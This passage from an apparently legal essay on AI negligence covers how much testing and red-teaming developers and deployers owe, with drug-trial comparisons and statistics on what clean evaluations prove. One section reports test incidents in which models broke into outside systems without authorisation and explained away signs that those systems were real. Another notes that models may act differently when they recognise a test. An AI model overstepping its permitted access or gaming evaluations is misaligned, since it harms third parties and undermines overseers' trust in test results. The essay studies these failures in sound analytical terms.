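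The federal appeals court upheld the verdict against the manufacturers. It held them to the knowledge and skill of an expert, which meant at a minimum keeping up with scientific discoveries. They also had to test their products and do research "commensurate with the dangers involved". A manufacturer could not "rely unquestioningly on others" to warn of a danger. Given these duties, the jury was entitled to find that the manufacturers could have foreseen the danger.

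The case is a good precedent for the customer, with some reservations. Borel's side won on strict liability, although the court described that standard as essentially similar to negligence when the complaint is about a missing warning. The manufacturers could also have learned of the general danger from published work, and testing would have shown how badly it affected one group of workers. The retailer is in much the same position, because the chemistry and chatbots' tendency to make mistakes are both well known. A developer whose model has a new kind of ability would find less published about its dangers.

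Constructive knowledge also has a limit. Manufacturers sometimes argue that even leading scientists could not have known of the danger when the product was sold. In *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas Corp* (1991), asbestos companies raised this "state of the art" defence against a shipyard electrician. The California Supreme Court allowed their evidence, as Casebriefs' *Anderson v. Owens Corning Fiberglass Corp* summarises, even though the claim was one of strict liability. The case for allowing it is at least as strong in negligence. An AI developer could therefore argue that the test that would have exposed the fault did not exist when it released the model. It could not make that argument about a test it knew of but had no time to run.

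Some courts do not recognise failure to test as a separate claim. In *Valentine v. Baxter Healthcare* (1999), a California appeal court declined to recognise an independent duty to do long-term tests when nobody knew what they would have shown. This reluctance is reasonable, because a missing test injures nobody by itself. In such a court, the customer should instead claim that the retailer launched a chatbot that gave dangerous advice, or failed to warn people about it. The customer can then use the missing test as evidence that the launch was careless.

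### When another week of red-teaming is worth its cost

*Borel* requires testing in proportion to the danger but gives no method for deciding when to stop. Drug makers must complete trials before selling a new drug, whereas an AI developer often decides for itself how long to test. The Hand formula can help with that decision if the burden of further testing includes losses from delay.

Suppose a developer is about to release a new model, and there is a 20% chance that it has a serious fault. If the model were released with the fault, it would cause $30 million of harm before anyone corrected it. A week of red-teaming has a 50% chance of finding the fault if there is one, and the developer would then fix it before release. The red team costs $100,000 a week, and each week of delay costs the developer and its customers another $600,000 in lost benefits, so the full burden of a week of testing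 is $700,000.

The first week prevents 20% × 50% × $30 million, or $3 million of expected harm, and is plainly worth it. If that week finds nothing, the developer has some reason to be reassured. Of 100 such models, 20 would have the fault and the red team would find it in 10. That leaves 90 models with a clean result, of which 10 still have the fault, so the chance has fallen to about 11%. Repeating the calculation for each further week without a discovery gives these figures:

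| Week | Chance of a fault at the start | Expected harm prevented |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | $3,000,000 |
| 2 | 11.1% | $1,667,000 |
| 3 | 5.9% | $882,000 |
| 4 | 3.0% | $455,000 |
| 5 | 1.5% | $231,000 |
| 6 | 0.8% | $116,000 |
| 7 | 0.4% | $58,000 |

The third week of testing is worth its $700,000 cost and the fourth is not, so reasonable care requires three weeks. But the developer might avoid most of the delay, perhaps by starting the red team while other work on the model continues. Each week would then cost only $100,000, and reasonable care would require six. A developer that says it had no time to test should therefore expect questions about its schedule. If the possible harm were a hundred times greater, even the seventh week would prevent $5.8 million of expected harm and would be worth the full $700,000.

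The 50% detection rate is probably the least reliable of these assumptions. Red-teamers tend to find the easy faults first, and people who keep trying the same kinds of prompt will find fewer new faults each week. A second week with new people and a different approach may be much more useful than another week with the same team and methods.

People can also disagree about which losses from delay should count. If the model would shorten hospital waiting lists, patients lose something each week it is delayed, and a court should take that into account. A developer's wish to launch before a competitor is a less persuasive reason to avoid delay, since much of its gain would be the competitor's loss. The Raine family's complaint, as Ramakrishnan summarises it, alleges that OpenAI brought forward a launch to beat Google by one day and overruled safety staff who wanted more time for red-teaming.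 OpenAI maintains that its testing was thorough.

In the example, stopping after one clean week instead of three would save the developer at most $1.4 million, but the two extra weeks would prevent $2.5 million of expected harm. A jury that accepted those figures could call the decision to stop negligent without knowing whether the model had a fault. The plaintiff would still have to prove that the extra weeks would have prevented the injury.

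### Dividing the tests between developer and deployer

The developer and the deployer know different things about the same model. *Acting with AI* (2026) lists foreseeability, control, authorisation and reliance among the factors that matter when an AI agent causes harm. Control is perhaps the most useful guide to who should run which test. The developer controls the training and the general safeguards, so it should look for faults that would appear in any business using the model. The deployer controls where the model works, what instructions it receives and what it may do there.

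*MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co.* (1916) helps to show why neither a model's developer nor the organization deploying it can leave everything to the other. Donald MacPherson was injured when a wheel on his Buick collapsed. Buick had bought the wheel from another company, but New York's highest court still held Buick liable. According to the headnote in Open Casebook's *Products Liability*, a manufacturer owes a duty of care if carelessness would make its product dangerous and the manufacturer knows that people other than the buyer will use it "without new tests". A developer is in that position if it sells a model to small shops that it knows will not test it. A hospital that builds the model into its own scheduling system has something in common with Buick, which put another company's part into a finished product. The comparison is imperfect because Buick could examine the wheel, while the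 hospital can only send queries to the model.

The hospital can still test a great deal without access to the weights. It could give the scheduling agent last year's surgical lists, with the names removed, and compare its rankings with the doctors'. It could write requests the way its nurses write them, with local abbreviations and missing details, and try different wordings of the agent's standing instructions. It should also test the agent's tools in a copy of the booking system, where mistakes hurt nobody. These tests should show what the agent does if a blood test is late or two patients have the same name, and whether it can cancel an operation without asking anyone.

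These tests bear on the defence in Abungu's example. If the fatal error did come from an interaction between the agent and the hospital's data, the developer may have had no way to reproduce it, but the hospital had the data and could have looked for the error. The developer's argument may then shift attention to the hospital more than it shows that nobody was careless.

An airline's tests would be simpler. It could ask the chatbot about each policy on its website, wording the question in several ways, and compare the answers with the published text. It should repeat the tests when it changes a policy or the developer supplies a new version of the model.

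It would be wasteful for every deployer to repeat the developer's tests. A hospital can reasonably rely on published results for tests that need white-box access or specialists it could not afford. It should first check that those tests used the same version of the model, with the same safeguards, on a task similar to its own. A high score on medical exam questions is poor evidence that an agent can rank a surgical list. The hospital also has less reason to rely on the developer's results if it has retrained the model or connected it to new tools. Abungu suggests that a jury could consider whether further training had changed a model so much that its original developer should not be liable.

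Reliance also depends on what the developer discloses. *Borel* again offers some guidance. The court held that selling through an intermediary did not by itself relieve a manufacturer of its duty to warn the final user, but it made an exception for an intermediary that learns of the danger, deliberately ignores it and passes the product on without a warning. So a developer that tells hospitals about a scheduling fault is in a much better position than one that mentions it only in an internal report, and a hospital that reads the warning and changes nothing will find it hard to blame the developer.

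### An airline's chatbot

The best-known ruling on a deployer's care over a chatbot is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. The chatbot replied that a customer who had already travelled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. It also linked to a page on the airline's website that said the reduction did not apply after travel. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied within the 90 days, but did not get the reduction.

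The claim was for negligent misrepresentation, a form of negligence that can cover purely financial loss when someone reasonably relies on a careless statement. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for the chatbot's statements. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission", because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. The tribunal held that a company must take reasonable care to ensure that its statements are accurate and not misleading, and that Air Canada had not done so. Customers had no reason to check one part of the website against another. With interest and fees, Moffatt received 812 Canadian dollars.

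The decision is well known, but it does not mention testing, and Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot. The tribunal had a wrong answer from the chatbot, a correct page on the same website, and no evidence of care from the airline. It is unclear whether the tribunal would have decided differently if Air Canada had shown that it asked the chatbot about every policy and corrected the mistakes it found. Hedley (2024), in a message titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149* to a mailing list of legal scholars, described the ruling as a low-level decision that analysed the problem rather superficially. The decision does show that a deployer cannot treat its chatbot as a separate party, and that a deployer that offers no evidence of care is likely to lose.

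### Care during the tests themselves

Testing can also harm people. In September 2026, Anthropic published an account of four incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests built by an outside partner. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the test environment connected. The models also lacked the released versions' cybersecurity safeguards, as is standard in such tests.

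The account is relevant to premise 2 because it describes a foreseeable type of behaviour that testing failed to bring out. Anthropic attributed the models' conduct partly to recklessness in pursuing a task and partly to a tendency to explain away evidence that the systems were real. It had reported milder forms of both in earlier system cards, but had never tested a model on a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no intended solution within its limits. Its testing before release did not reveal how severe the problem was. A firm can therefore know what kind of fault to look for, test at length, and still miss the situation in which the fault becomes serious.

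The organisations whose systems the models entered would have a simpler complaint. A test that asks a capable model to break into computers is dangerous to outsiders if the test environment has an open internet connection, whatever anyone knew about the model's tendencies. Checking the connection before each run is a very small burden compared with the harm it could prevent, so the Hand formula strongly favours it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) acknowledged a failure of operational security and said that the company had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment.

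Anthropic now asks outside testers that run its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to verify before every evaluation that the environment is isolated. It also asks them to tell the model what it may not do, confirm that the task has a solution, and watch each run so that they can stop it. These measures help show what a careful tester can do and how the work might be divided, though adopting a precaution after an accident does not prove that its earlier absence was careless. The partner that builds a test is best placed to check its connections, while the developer decides who may run a model without its usual safeguards.

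Isolation is not always possible. In a separate incident, the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave a model internet access for a test, and the model took unauthorised actions online. In a case like that, a court would have to ask whether the test needed a live connection, how closely the testers watched the model, and how quickly they could stop it.

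## The comparison with drugs whose mechanism is unknown

Drug companies also sell products that nobody fully understands. Doctors have used general anaesthetics since the 1840s, and scientists still disagree about how these drugs make people unconscious. Psychiatrists have prescribed lithium for half a century to steady patients' moods, and nobody is sure why it works. A psychiatrist who prescribes lithium with proper care is not negligent just because its mechanism is unknown. If trials are enough to justify such drugs, perhaps evaluations can justify releasing a model that cannot be inspected.

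### The argument from medicine

The law lets companies sell drugs whose mechanism nobody knows, because trials have shown what those drugs do to patients. Evaluations, red-teaming and monitoring can likewise show what a model does when people use it. On this argument, the law can accept uninspectable models on the same terms.

The claim about the law is correct, at least in the United States. A drug's mechanism is the biological interaction that produces its effect. The Food and Drug Administration does not require a company to know the mechanism if the drug is safe and has some benefit, as *Computational analyses of mechanism of action (MoA)* explains. Metformin, a common treatment for type 2 diabetes, entered trials in the 1980s, and scientists still do not fully understand how it works.

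*Non-clinical studies required for new drug development* describes how a company can develop a drug without knowing its mechanism. Researchers sometimes screen substances for a useful effect without first choosing a molecule in the body to target. They may look for the mechanism later, even while patients are taking the drug in trials, and may never find it. Training a language model is similar in one respect, because the learning algorithm keeps whatever weights produce better answers.

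Estimates of how many drugs have unknown mechanisms vary. *Comparison of drug approvals of the FDA and EMA* (2025) lists 49 drugs with unclear mechanisms among 583 that the FDA approved between 2013 and 2023, or about 8%. Older figures suggested that 7% of approved drugs had no known primary target, the molecule a drug acts on, and that up to 18% lacked a well-defined mechanism. But a literature search reported in *Identifying Mechanism-of-Action Targets for Drugs and Probes* found targets for all but 13 FDA-approved drugs. Knowing a drug's target does not always explain its effect, since a chemist can know which enzymes lithium blocks without knowing why the patient's mood improves.

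Drugs whose mechanism is unknown are a minority, whereas no large language model can currently be inspected in the scientific sense. Regulators have usually had some knowledge of a drug's mechanism as well as its trial results. Companies that understand the mechanism well can sometimes shorten or skip the second phase of trials. By the same reasoning, a developer that cannot explain its model should expect to test it more.

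In 2019, the philosopher Alex London defended the use of opaque AI in medicine against critics who wanted such systems to explain their recommendations. Engineers understand the relevant causes well enough to explain why a bridge will stand, but in London's view, doctors seldom have that kind of understanding. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and their confident theories have sometimes hurt patients. For example, surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing more tissue would stop breast cancer from returning, until clinical trials proved them wrong. London concludes that when people understand causes this poorly, they should trust careful measurement of results more than explanations.

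Some medical ethicists disagree. *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) defends interpretability against the charge that putting it before accuracy is a "lethal prejudice". In a 2025 review of the debate, Blackman finds a compelling case against black-box systems that act autonomously, but not against every medical AI tool that lacks an explanation. That distinction is relevant to the hospital whose scheduling agent can rearrange operations by itself.

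London's conclusion is also too narrow to support the argument from medicine. He wants regulators to limit each system to the specific tasks on which it has been shown to be accurate. He also wants trials that compare it with ordinary care before doctors use it, and further checks afterwards. A developer that releases a model for almost any purpose cannot claim his support unless it meets those conditions.

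### How drug testing earns trust

A drug company normally first tests a drug on cells and animals, to learn which doses are toxic and what dose people might safely take. It then tests the drug on people in three phases. In phase 1, researchers give it to perhaps 20 to 100 volunteers, mainly to find a tolerable dose. In phase 2, they give it to up to several hundred patients to see whether it seems to help. In phase 3, they compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment in roughly 300 to 3,000 patients.

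Researchers normally decide at random which phase 3 patients receive the new drug. If doctors chose, they might pick healthier patients, who would have done better anyway. Random assignment spreads healthier and sicker patients across both groups, so a large difference in results probably comes from the drug. Where possible, neither the patients nor the people assessing them know who is taking the new drug, because hope can influence how patients report their symptoms and how doctors record them.

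The company also names its main endpoint, the result that will count as success, before the trial begins. Suppose it instead measured 20 unrelated outcomes for a useless drug, each with a 5% chance of looking good by luck. The chance that at least one would look good is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, and the company could report only that one. An AI developer that runs many evaluations and publishes only the favorable results creates the same problem.

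Even an endpoint fixed in advance can mislead if it measures the wrong thing. In the 1980s, doctors gave certain drugs to heart attack survivors because the drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats, which were a sign of danger. When researchers counted deaths in a trial of roughly 1,500 patients, 63 patients taking one of two such drugs had died, compared with 26 taking a placebo. Likewise, a model's score on a written safety test is useful only if it predicts injuries.

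The FDA reviews the company's data before a drug can be sold, and it can refuse approval. According to figures London cites, about nine in ten drugs that enter development are never approved, and half of those that reach phase 3 fail there. This failure rate is part of the reason to trust the drugs that pass. A court assessing a developer's evaluations could usefully ask whether any model had failed them and, if so, how the developer responded.

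Testing continues less formally after approval. Doctors and patients report suspected side effects, and the company must report serious and unexpected ones to the FDA within 15 days. The FDA can require new studies or a stronger warning. It needs these powers because a trial of 3,000 people will probably miss a reaction that affects one person in 10,000.

### What the Vioxx trials missed

Merck began selling Vioxx in 1999 as a painkiller that was easier on the stomach than older drugs. About 5,000 people had taken it in trials before approval, and the results showed no increased risk of heart attack.

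Researchers then ran a larger trial, called VIGOR, in which they gave 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis either Vioxx or naproxen, an older painkiller. The patients on Vioxx had about half as many serious stomach problems, as Merck had hoped. But 0.4% of them had heart attacks, against 0.1% of those on naproxen. Merck attributed the difference to naproxen protecting the heart. The trial could not show whether this was true because none of the patients took a placebo. The FDA added information about the heart risk to the label in 2002, and Vioxx stayed on sale.

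A Merck trial of whether Vioxx prevented growths in the bowel also showed that the drug raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. The trial compared Vioxx with a placebo in 2,586 people over three years. Heart attacks, strokes and similar events affected 46 people on Vioxx and 26 on placebo. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004, by which time about 80 million people had taken it. In 2007 it agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle most of the American lawsuits, without admitting fault.

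Vioxx caused harm even though Merck knew how it worked. In 1999, researchers found that drugs of this type reduced a substance that helps prevent blood clots without reducing another that promotes them. That finding was a reason to run a trial designed to count heart attacks, much as a tool for inspecting a model can suggest what to ask it. But it took a trial with a placebo group to show how large the danger was.

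The example partly supports the argument from medicine, because measuring results eventually revealed the harm. It also shows that a product can pass every required test and still be dangerous on a large scale. The four years between the first worrying results and the withdrawal probably matter most for negligence, since Merck had a warning sign during that time and an innocent explanation for it. A developer that finds a few alarming conversations and attributes them to unusual users is in a similar position.

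### What tort law adds to approval

A drug company still has a duty of care after regulators approve its drug. In 2000, a clinic in Vermont injected Diana Levine, a musician, with Wyeth's anti-nausea drug Phenergan. The drug entered an artery, gangrene set in, and surgeons amputated her forearm. A jury found that Wyeth had not warned clearly enough about the injection method the clinic used. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the US Supreme Court held that the FDA's approval of the label did not bar her claim, because Wyeth remained responsible for the label and could have strengthened the warning without waiting for the FDA's permission.

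A Pennsylvania case concerned whether a company could be liable for selling a drug at all. Catherine Lance took Redux, a Wyeth diet drug, for several months in 1997. The label prominently warned of pulmonary hypertension, a dangerous rise in blood pressure in the lungs. She was diagnosed with the condition in 2004 and died within a month. Her mother claimed that Redux was too dangerous for anyone and that Wyeth should never have sold it. She did not challenge the label. Wyeth argued that people injured by a prescription drug could sue only over impurities or poor warnings.

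In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Justice Saylor rejected that limit, writing for a majority of Pennsylvania's highest court. He described a drug company's duty as a continuum that runs from giving a warning, to giving a stronger one, to keeping the drug off the market or withdrawing it. Following the FDA's rules is evidence of care, but it does not make a company immune from liability. The court had to assume that the mother's allegations were true, so it did not decide whether Wyeth had been careless.

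The same continuum would suit an AI developer. A developer that learns of a dangerous fault might warn deployers, restrict certain uses, or withdraw the model, depending on how serious the fault is. The developer is also in a weaker position than Wyeth, which could point out that a regulator had examined its drug and judged it safe. Wyeth argued that juries lack the knowledge to second-guess the FDA, but a developer cannot make that argument if no regulator has approved its model.

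Federal law may bar some claims that Pennsylvania would allow. In *Mutual Pharmaceutical v. Bartlett* (2013), the Supreme Court barred a claim based on a state rule that an FDA-approved generic drug could not satisfy without a change that federal law forbade. It rejected the argument that the maker could obey both laws by not selling the drug. For medical devices, Congress expressly limited state claims. Sharkey (2024), in *A Products Liability Framework for AI*, explains that most claims fail if the device passed the FDA's rigorous review, which takes about 1,200 hours on average. Claims survive if the device went through a lighter review of about 20 hours, which checks only whether the device is substantially similar to one already on sale.

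Sharkey wants AI law to draw on this combination of regulation and lawsuits. Trials before approval reveal some of a drug's risks, but others emerge once it reaches far more people, with more varied illnesses and habits. Sharkey would let a lawsuit proceed if it raises a risk that the FDA has not considered, but the suit should fail if the FDA has already weighed that risk. This would give the company a reason to take new evidence to the regulator promptly. In this way, lawsuits would bring out information that regulators need, especially in the early years of a technology, when nobody knows enough to write good rules.

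Her proposal uses products liability, while the argument about testing concerns negligence. The two are closer than they sound, because the usual test for a defective design weighs risks against benefits, much as negligence does. She also argues that courts can deal with opacity by asking whether the developer or the user could have prevented the harm more cheaply, which doesn't require tracing how the model produced its output. This approach seems workable for the bleach answer, which the retailer could have found for a few thousand dollars, but it is harder to apply when nobody knows what precaution would have worked.

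Mark Geistfeld leads the American Law Institute's project on civil liability for AI. In the Consumer Finance Monitor interview *AI Liability Comes Into Focus* (2026), he calls drugs the closest comparison for proving causation, because a model's behaviour, like a drug's side effects, is probabilistic. Doctors may know that a drug harms 3% of patients without knowing which ones.

In the placebo trial of Vioxx, heart attacks and similar events occurred at a rate of 1.50 per 100 patients a year on the drug and 0.78 on placebo. The drug therefore accounted for about 0.72 of the 1.50, or 48%. A patient who had a heart attack while taking Vioxx and relied on these figures alone would fall just short of proving that the drug "more likely than not" caused it. Geistfeld warns that if injured people can never prove causation, the duty of care means nothing in practice, but he does not think courts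 should simply excuse them from proving it.

An injured chatbot user often has better evidence of what caused the injury than a patient does. The conversation log shows that the retailer's chatbot recommended the descaler, whereas no record shows which heart attacks Vioxx caused. It is less clear what further testing would have changed. Like Abraham and Sharkey, Geistfeld thinks people overstate the black-box problem. He still expects opacity to matter in some cases, and these may need narrow rules of strict liability.

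### Where models differ from drugs

Every lithium tablet contains the same active substance that patients took in the trials, but a model may change every few months, and a deployer can rewrite its standing instructions in an afternoon. The FDA faced this problem with medical software and at first approved only "locked" algorithms, which do not change with use. In 2023 it outlined a more flexible approach, which Sharkey describes. A manufacturer can submit a plan that specifies future changes, explains how it will make them, and assesses their benefits and risks. If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again.

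A retailer could write a simple version of such a plan. No new model would go live until it had safely answered the 400 product questions and some new ones that the developer had never seen. This is a good answer for routine updates, but it is less convincing for a new generation of models, which may have unexpected abilities that nobody can plan tests for.

Drugs also have a defined purpose. The FDA approves a drug for particular conditions, and the drug's trials concentrate on patients who have them. Doctors may prescribe it for other conditions, but they have medical training and can examine the patient. By contrast, Ramakrishnan describes foundation models, the large models behind today's chatbots and agents, as among the most general-purpose technologies ever devised. No set of trials could cover all of a model's uses, and people often follow its advice without a professional checking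 it first.

A deployer can make the comparison with drugs closer by narrowing what the model is used for. In 2018, the FDA authorised IDx-DR, software that detects diabetic eye disease without a doctor interpreting the image. Its maker had tested it on 900 people with diabetes in ordinary primary care clinics. Because the software did one task for one group of patients, the trial could test it on the work it would actually do. A retailer's chatbot that answers only questions about the retailer's products is closer to IDx-DR than the underlying model is when offered to everyone.

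Even then, it matters who is in the trial. Sharkey cites research showing that an FDA plan to make drug trials more diverse failed to improve the representation of Black patients. Geistfeld gives the example of a diagnostic model trained only on white men, which will foreseeably do worse for everyone else. Likewise, a retailer whose testers all write fluent English may learn little about how its chatbot answers customers who don't.

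A drug trial on a random sample of patients gives a good estimate of the risk to similar patients, who rarely try to make their medicine more dangerous. Some users of an AI model work hard to make it misbehave, so testing it on a random sample of ordinary questions gives a much worse estimate of the risk they pose. Such a user may search for the one wording that defeats a safeguard and then post it online for others to copy.

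Drug regulators have some experience with deliberate misuse. People crush opioid painkillers to snort or inject them, so companies have developed tablets that resist crushing. The FDA advises those companies to have laboratories try to defeat the tablets before sale, which amounts to red-teaming. But after Endo reformulated its painkiller Opana ER in 2012, some people who had snorted the drug began to inject it instead, and shared needles contributed to an HIV outbreak in Indiana. The FDA asked Endo to withdraw the drug in 2017. Regulators can therefore test for deliberate misuse, but they cannot assume that people will use only the methods the testers tried.

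An AI model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested, a problem that doesn't arise with the drug itself. The people in a drug trial can know they are in one, but researchers deal with this by giving some of them placebos and not telling anyone who received which. Researchers have no equally reliable way to hide a test from a model, so this is perhaps the hardest difference for defenders of the comparison to answer.

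The last difference is who decides what counts as passing. Drug companies, like AI developers, pay for and run most of their own tests. But the FDA comments on the design, sees the data, and can keep the drug off the market. Ramakrishnan calls pre-release regulation of foundation models "anemic" and says society relies heavily on developers to discover the risks. He wants government bodies or neutral experts to have the power to make sure developers investigate properly. Courts can do part of this by examining a developer's choice of tests after someone has been hurt, but they see only the cases that people bring and cannot prevent the first injury.

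### A randomised trial with 153 novices

Researchers can sometimes apply the methods of a drug trial directly to AI. One serious fear about advanced models is that they might help untrained people make biological weapons. Models do well on written tests of laboratory knowledge, but making a weapon also takes practical skill. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, set out to measure the effect of AI assistance in a real laboratory.

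Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet without AI. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants attempted, without human guidance, five tasks that together resembled the steps for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers had registered completion of the three central tasks as their main endpoint in advance, and the staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

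Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed all three tasks, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better at growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3% of the group without AI, though this result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. People with AI also tended to get further through the steps of each task. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

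This is better evidence about practical danger than a written test. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the others would succeed. A developer that relied on test scores alone might have made a similar mistake. The written tests seem to have overstated the danger here, but they might understate it in another field.

The trial does not rule out that the models helped. So few people finished that the results fit anything from a large reduction in the success rate to an increase of about 2.6 times. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial like theirs would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it. In a later analysis of all five tasks combined, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, though the results were also compatible with no effect.

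The trial has other limits as evidence about whether a model is safe to release. It measured average novices, while the greatest danger may come from a few determined people with some training. Hong and colleagues caution against using the results to estimate the worst case. The models ran without their safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests, so the trial measured what the models could contribute, not how well the released products were protected. The participants also did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory.

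Timing was another problem. OpenAI released GPT-5 about two weeks before the trial ended, and participants in the AI group could use it. A drug trial would not let patients switch to a new compound partway through. The paper appeared six months after the last session, by which time developers had moved on to newer models.

A company defending the release of one of the tested models could cite the trial as evidence that the risk was lower than people had feared, but not as proof of its own care, because the results came out after the release. A developer would have to run such a trial before release to use it in the decision, and eight weeks in a laboratory would be a long delay for most products. Under the Hand formula, that delay is easiest to justify for a model that might help someone cause a catastrophe, but a trial of 153 people would be far too small to detect a slight increase in that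 risk.

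## What a passed evaluation shows

A passed evaluation rules out less than it seems to. A developer can put 10,000 questions to a model overnight and count the dangerous answers. If there are none, the developer will want to tell a court that the model was safe to release. Premise 3 would support that claim, because it treats test results as a good enough guide to how a model behaves in use, at least when someone keeps monitoring it.

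### The rule of three

Suppose the retailer tests the chatbot with its 400 questions and gets no dangerous answers. The true failure rate could still be above zero, since 400 questions can easily miss a rare failure. It is useful to ask how high the rate could be before a clean result would be surprising.

If the chatbot fails with probability p on each question, and the questions are independent of one another, the chance of n clean answers in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians conventionally call a result surprising if it would happen less than 5% of the time. The highest failure rate that is still compatible with the clean result is therefore the one for which

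(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

By the rule of three, the upper bound on the failure rate for the retailer's 400 questions is 3/400, or 0.75%. If the true rate were higher, the test would have turned up at least one dangerous answer more than 95% of the time. The bound is the highest rate the test did not rule out, and the true rate may be far lower.

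For a developer whose model handles 100 million conversations a day, the rule gives these figures:

| Clean test runs | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1 in 133 | 750,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 3,333 | 30,000 |
| 1 million | 1 in 333,333 | 300 |
| 300 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 |

If a model is used 100 million times a day, 10,000 test runs without a failure cannot rule out 30,000 failures a day. To lower the upper bound on the failure rate to one in 100 million, the developer would need about 300 million runs without a failure. Drug trials can miss rare reactions for the same reason, although no drug has 100 million new users every day.

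The rule also shows how little the retailer's test supports the figures used in the Hand formula. In the earlier example, testing and blocking bad answers cut the chance of a serious injury to 0.5% a year. Suppose customers ask 1,000 questions a year about hazardous products, and one dangerous answer in 50 leads to a serious injury. A 0.5% chance of injury then means one dangerous answer in every 4,000. To support that figure by testing alone, the retailer would need 12,000 clean answers. Its 400 clean answers are consistent with a yearly chance of injury as high as roughly 14%. Software can easily ask 12,000 questions, but someone still has to mark the answers.

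### Why the assumptions fail

The rule of three assumes that the trials are independent, meaning that one result doesn't help predict the next. Tests of language models rarely meet this condition. A chatbot chooses its words partly at random, so a tester can ask 100 questions 100 times each and report 10,000 runs. But if some wordings reliably produce the bleach answer and others never do, the repeats add almost no information. The tester has in effect run 100 trials, and the upper bound is 3%, not 0.03%. Having another model write 10,000 variations also provides less information than 10,000 independent trials would, because variations on one idea tend to succeed or fail together.

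The rule also assumes that the test questions and the questions people will ask are drawn at random from the same pool. The retailer's staff will probably write tidy sentences about one product at a time. Customers describe two stains at once, leave out the product's name, or come back twenty messages later to complain that the first suggestion didn't work. Their questions also change with the season, the news and the model's abilities.

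Even an honestly reported incident rate depends on which runs are counted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes two searches for cases like those in which its models broke into real systems during tests. The company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought the model could have reached the internet, and found three incidents, or one in 47,000. It later searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found four, or one in 120 million. The second rate is about 2,500 times lower, but only 9.2 million of those transcripts showed any sign of internet access, which a model needs to break into outside systems.

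Grading is another source of error. Developers usually have a second model grade the answers, and if that grader misses half of the dangerous ones, the true upper bound is twice what the rule gives.

### Why red-teaming gives no failure rate

Red-teamers don't try to resemble ordinary users, so the rule of three doesn't apply to their results. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how outside testers find new risks, look for ways round safeguards, and contribute expert knowledge that the developer lacks. For example, red-teamers discovered that GPT-4o's speech feature sometimes imitated the voice of the person talking to it. A developer that hadn't thought of this fault could not have written an evaluation for it.

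Red-teaming reports often give an attack success rate, the share of attempts that produced a harmful response. This differs from a failure rate, though the two are easily confused. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) warns that the figure describes one session and may not be reproducible. It also depends heavily on the choice of attempts, so a banking chatbot should be tested with attempts that concern banking.

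Suppose the retailer's red-teamer gets the bleach answer in 12 of 200 attempts. The 6% success rate reflects the red-teamer's skill as well as the chatbot's faults. Customers might get the same answer once in a million conversations if the successful prompts were elaborate, or every day if one of them was simply "what else can I add?" Even 200 failed attempts would not show that the rate among customers is below 3/200, because each attempt built on the last and the prompts were not a random sample of what customers ask.

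Prompts chosen because they cause trouble are also a poor guide to whether a new model is better than the old one. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) tested one of OpenAI's standard sets of difficult prompts, taken from real conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. In 13 cases, the real rate of some misbehaviour had changed substantially from one model to the next. The prompts correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall in seven of them, about what guessing would achieve.

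In a negligence case, red-teaming is therefore most informative when it produces a bad answer. A single one about bleach proves that the chatbot can give such answers and that the retailer knew it could. The retailer could then measure how often this happens by searching its chat logs for messages similar to the successful prompt, putting them to the chatbot, and counting the bad answers. Ahmad and colleagues describe a similar process at OpenAI, which uses red-teamers' findings to build automated evaluations.

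### Forecasting rare failures

Developers would like to predict failures that are too rare to appear in their tests. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to extrapolate from a small test. It points out that developers who instead search harder for failures may find some so rare that no user would ever meet them, and may miss others by looking in the wrong place.

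The method uses information that a pass-or-fail test discards, which is each question's *elicitation probability*, the chance that any one answer to it will show the behaviour the tester is worried about. A question that gets a safe answer today might get a dangerous one on the thousandth try. One behaviour in the study, telling users which household products make chlorine gas, was close to the retailer's problem.

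A small chance of a dangerous answer matters when a model answers many questions. If people ask 100,000 questions and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a dangerous answer, the chance of at least one such answer is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99.99%. A tester who tried a few hundred of those questions once each would probably have seen nothing wrong.

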